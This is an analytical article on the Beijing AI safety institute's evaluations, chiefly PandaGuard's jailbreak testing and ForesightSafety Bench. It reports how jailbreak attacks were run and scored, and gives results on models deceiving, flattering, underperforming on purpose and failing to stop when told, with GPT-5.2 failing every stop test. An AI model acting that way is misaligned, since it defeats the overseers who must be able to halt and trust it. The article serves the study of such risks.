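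According to Xinhua's *Beijing researchers release safety detection tool for OpenClaw* (2026), the free tool, Foresight ClawAudit, scans more than 30 checkpoints in eight categories and can detect over 270 known vulnerabilities. At its release in March, it only warned users about problems, although Zeng said automatic fixes would follow. He also said no single tool could catch every risk. Beijing-AISI released it jointly with the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which Zeng founded. Neither Concordia nor Xinhua reports an independent test of it.

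The closest thing to an outside assessment concerns a November 2025 report on global AI governance, which Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference. It proposes a system centred on the United Nations, in which countries would:

- share tools for testing AI models and warn each other about dangerous ones
- agree on a common scale for classifying risks, as they do for nuclear accidents
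- coordinate in an emergency, for example by suspending risky experiments or halting the use of a model

A new platform mandated by the UN General Assembly could eventually oversee compliance, and international conventions could make some duties binding. The report also criticises export controls and uses the phrase "community with a shared future for humankind", which is standard in Chinese diplomacy. It therefore fits the institute's stated aim of amplifying China's voice abroad.

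In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Concordia judged that the report gave far more attention to frontier risks than the conference's earlier publications. It thought the report could influence the Cyberspace Administration, which organises the conference and is China's main AI regulator. But it noted that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks there, with little interest from political leaders so far.

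Concordia gave Zeng's affiliation as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and didn't mention Beijing-AISI, but the report lists him under both. Its writing group also included people from the conference and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and around 40 experts contributed. It is best described as a conference report that Zeng co-led and some of the institute's staff helped write.

The institute has a slightly stronger claim to the sequel, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It lists Zeng's affiliations as Renmin University of China and Beijing-AISI, and CASIA no longer appears in the writing group. It uses 22 indicators drawn from public information to assess how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The report recommends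 testing models for dangerous abilities before release and deciding in advance which results would be unacceptable. According to a disclaimer, the conclusions don't represent any institution's position, presumably including Beijing-AISI's.

### PandaGuard: 49 models and their resistance to jailbreaks

Papers that list the institute as an affiliation are better evidence of its technical work than papers found by searching for Yi Zeng's name, because another AI safety researcher has the same name. In both evaluations discussed here, Zeng lists Beijing-AISI as his first affiliation and gives an email address at the institute.

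In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Their software puts a harmful request through one of 19 attack methods, applies a defence if the researchers have chosen one, and sends the result to the model. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the response. In the main results, an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the maximum score of 10.

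The team tested 49 models. Without added defences, attacks on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with more than 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Defences typically cut success rates by a third to a half, but none was best in every respect. Newer models were not reliably safer, and some Qwen3 models did worse than the previous generation. The judges disagreed often enough to affect the results.

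Shen and colleagues published their code, settings and results, so others can check the work. But the study measures only how easily someone can talk a model into a harmful answer, which provides little evidence about whether the model could plan a cyberattack or would deceive its users.

### ForesightSafety Bench: a much wider test

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) is the institute's broadest known evaluation. It tested 22 models from American and Chinese companies against 94 types of risk, although it did not run every test on every model. The risks fall into three groups: basic harms such as privacy violations and help with crime, newer risks such as deception and loss of control, and problems in particular industries such as finance and health care.

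In most tests, the researchers gave a model a prompt and had GPT-4o judge whether the response was unsafe. Some tests added one of five well-known jailbreak templates. For behaviour that a model might hide, they compared its answers in two situations. To test for flattery, for example, they asked a factual question, then asked it again, adding that the user believed a particular wrong answer. To test whether a model would deliberately underperform, they told it that the user was on a free plan and should get worse service.

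The percentages below show how often five of the models gave an unsafe response or carried out an unsafe instruction.

| Model | Basic harms, direct request | Basic harms, with jailbreak | Unsafe robot instructions | Deception and manipulation | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 65.5 | 60.7 | 36.7 |
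| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 68.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 33.1 | 12.7 | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 30.5 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 42.7 |

Most models refused direct requests for basic harms but did much worse on the newer risks. No model was safest across all risks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score for catastrophic risks but the highest for unsafe robot instructions, where GPT-5.2 did best at 9%. In a test of whether models obey a human who tells them to stop, GPT-5.2 failed every time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time.

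These results bear on the institute's independence. Doubao-Seed-1.8, a Chinese model, had the worst average for catastrophic risks of all 22 models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version built for long reasoning, was far easier to jailbreak than the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 (45% versus 10%). Beijing-AISI can evidently publish unflattering results about named Chinese models, at least in English-language research papers. It is less clear whether it could do so in a Chinese-language report for the public or regulators.

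The categories also help show what the institute means by *anquan*. Tong and colleagues test for help with biological and chemical weapons, resistance to shutdown, and self-replication, all risks a foreign safety institute would recognise. One category, "historical or political distortion", could include departures from the Party's account of events, but it is a small part of what they test.

The numbers need care, for several reasons:

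- **The judge was also a contestant.** GPT-4o scored many of the responses and was one of the 22 models. PandaGuard had already found that different judges reach different verdicts, which is a good reason not to rely on one.
- **Some of the tests are small.** The researchers wrote 140 cases for seven kinds of deceptive or manipulative behaviour, or about 20 for each, so one answer can move a score by about five percentage points.
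- **Some of the tests may not measure what their names suggest.** The test for unsupervised behaviour uses GPQA, an existing set of very hard science questions, which seems to measure scientific knowledge at least as much as safety.
- **The jailbreaks were familiar.** On dangerous science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 25% of direct requests but under 2% of those with a jailbreak added. It may simply have recognised the templates, which come from a public collection.
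- **There are signs of haste.** The paper counts 20 main risk areas in one place and 22 in another. Two models score 0.09 and 0.11 in a column where all the others have whole-number percentages, so these are probably fractions that should read 9% and 11%.

The catastrophic-risk scores are the easiest to misread. Several models scored 100% for "malicious self-replication", but the test consisted of questions about imagined scenarios. The models gave answers that GPT-4o classified as unsafe, and none of them copied itself to another computer.

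Tong and colleagues also go beyond their evidence in places. They suggest that specialising a model in reasoning may inevitably weaken its safety, and cite the two DeepSeek versions as support. But DeepSeek may have given the Speciale version less safety training, and the comparison can't rule that out.

The institute also produces theory. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out ideas about how humans and advanced AI might live together. One co-author lists affiliations with both Beijing-AISI and Wenge Technology, which appears to be the institute's partner company Zhongke Wenge.

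### Comparison with CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab

CAICT gets more attention from analysts, and its tests are more closely tied to industry. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding recalls in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* judging it "the clear standout in terms of regular updates" among three Chinese evaluations he reviewed in 2025. He attributes this partly to CAICT's work with an industry alliance to get companies to take part.

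CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to *AI Safety in China*. This figure is more useful than a broad safety score to someone worried about cyberattacks, because it measures whether the code works.

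But ChinAI points out that CAICT anonymizes most of its results, so a reader can learn that two of the 15 models were high risk but not which two. Beijing-AISI names every model, probably because it doesn't need companies to register. It tested models that anyone could download or pay to use, while CAICT invites companies to register and gives them certificates afterwards. Companies might be less willing to register if a bad result would appear under their name.

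Until 2026 Beijing-AISI also covered a wider range of risks than CAICT. Concordia AI noted that CAICT's published results for 2025 dealt only with hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026 CAICT announced version 2.0 of its benchmark, which adds deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and the safety of AI agents. This brings its stated scope much closer to Beijing-AISI's, but the tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia could not tell when CAICT would test the rest.

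CAICT and Beijing-AISI may also have different priorities. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. Three months later, Beijing-AISI already had a full set of tests for loss of control.

Shanghai AI Lab is the closer rival on frontier risks. It developed a framework for managing them with Concordia AI in 2025 and published a technical report applying it to a group of leading models. Tong and colleagues list the seven areas it covered:

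- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

ForesightSafety Bench overlaps with most of this list and also covers robots, the environment and individual industries, but it has no separate category for AI-run research or collusion. Tong and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for concentrating on known hazards, but this hardly applies to the Shanghai report they have just described.

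Shanghai AI Lab has also contributed to more realistic tests. In PACEbench, which it built with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, models attack simulated computer networks. None of the seven models tested got past real cyber defences. Beijing-AISI's question-and-answer tests are broader but reveal less about what a model could do.

### Why analysts say so little

Analysts did not comment on the institute's work in 2024 because the institute was a few weeks old and had produced little. That reason is weaker after the release of PandaGuard, and it doesn't explain why they haven't commented on ForesightSafety Bench, which covers more types of risk than most of the Chinese evaluations they do discuss.

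The analysts' interest in national bodies partly explains why they give Beijing-AISI's work less attention. Singer and colleagues were explaining CnAISDA, and much of Concordia's newsletter concerns ministries, regulators and standards committees. CAICT's tests matter to readers of such work because companies and officials use them, whereas no analyst reports that anyone has relied on a Beijing-AISI evaluation to approve, change or withdraw a model. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Concordia also summarises technical papers and gave several paragraphs to PACEbench. Concordia does have closer ties to Shanghai AI Lab, its partner on the 2025 framework. It has also worked with model developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was a joint project with Z.AI, formerly Zhipu.

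Confusion over who did the work probably matters too. PandaGuard has 11 authors, all from Zeng's laboratory at CASIA, and only three also listed Beijing-AISI. ForesightSafety Bench has 21 authors, 20 of whom listed the institute, but 17 of those also listed the CASIA laboratory. Three people who listed only the CASIA laboratory in 2025 had added Beijing-AISI by 2026. The institute may have been recruiting, or Zeng's existing team may have started using its name more often. Either way, an outsider could reasonably credit the same work to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as Concordia did with the World Internet Conference report.
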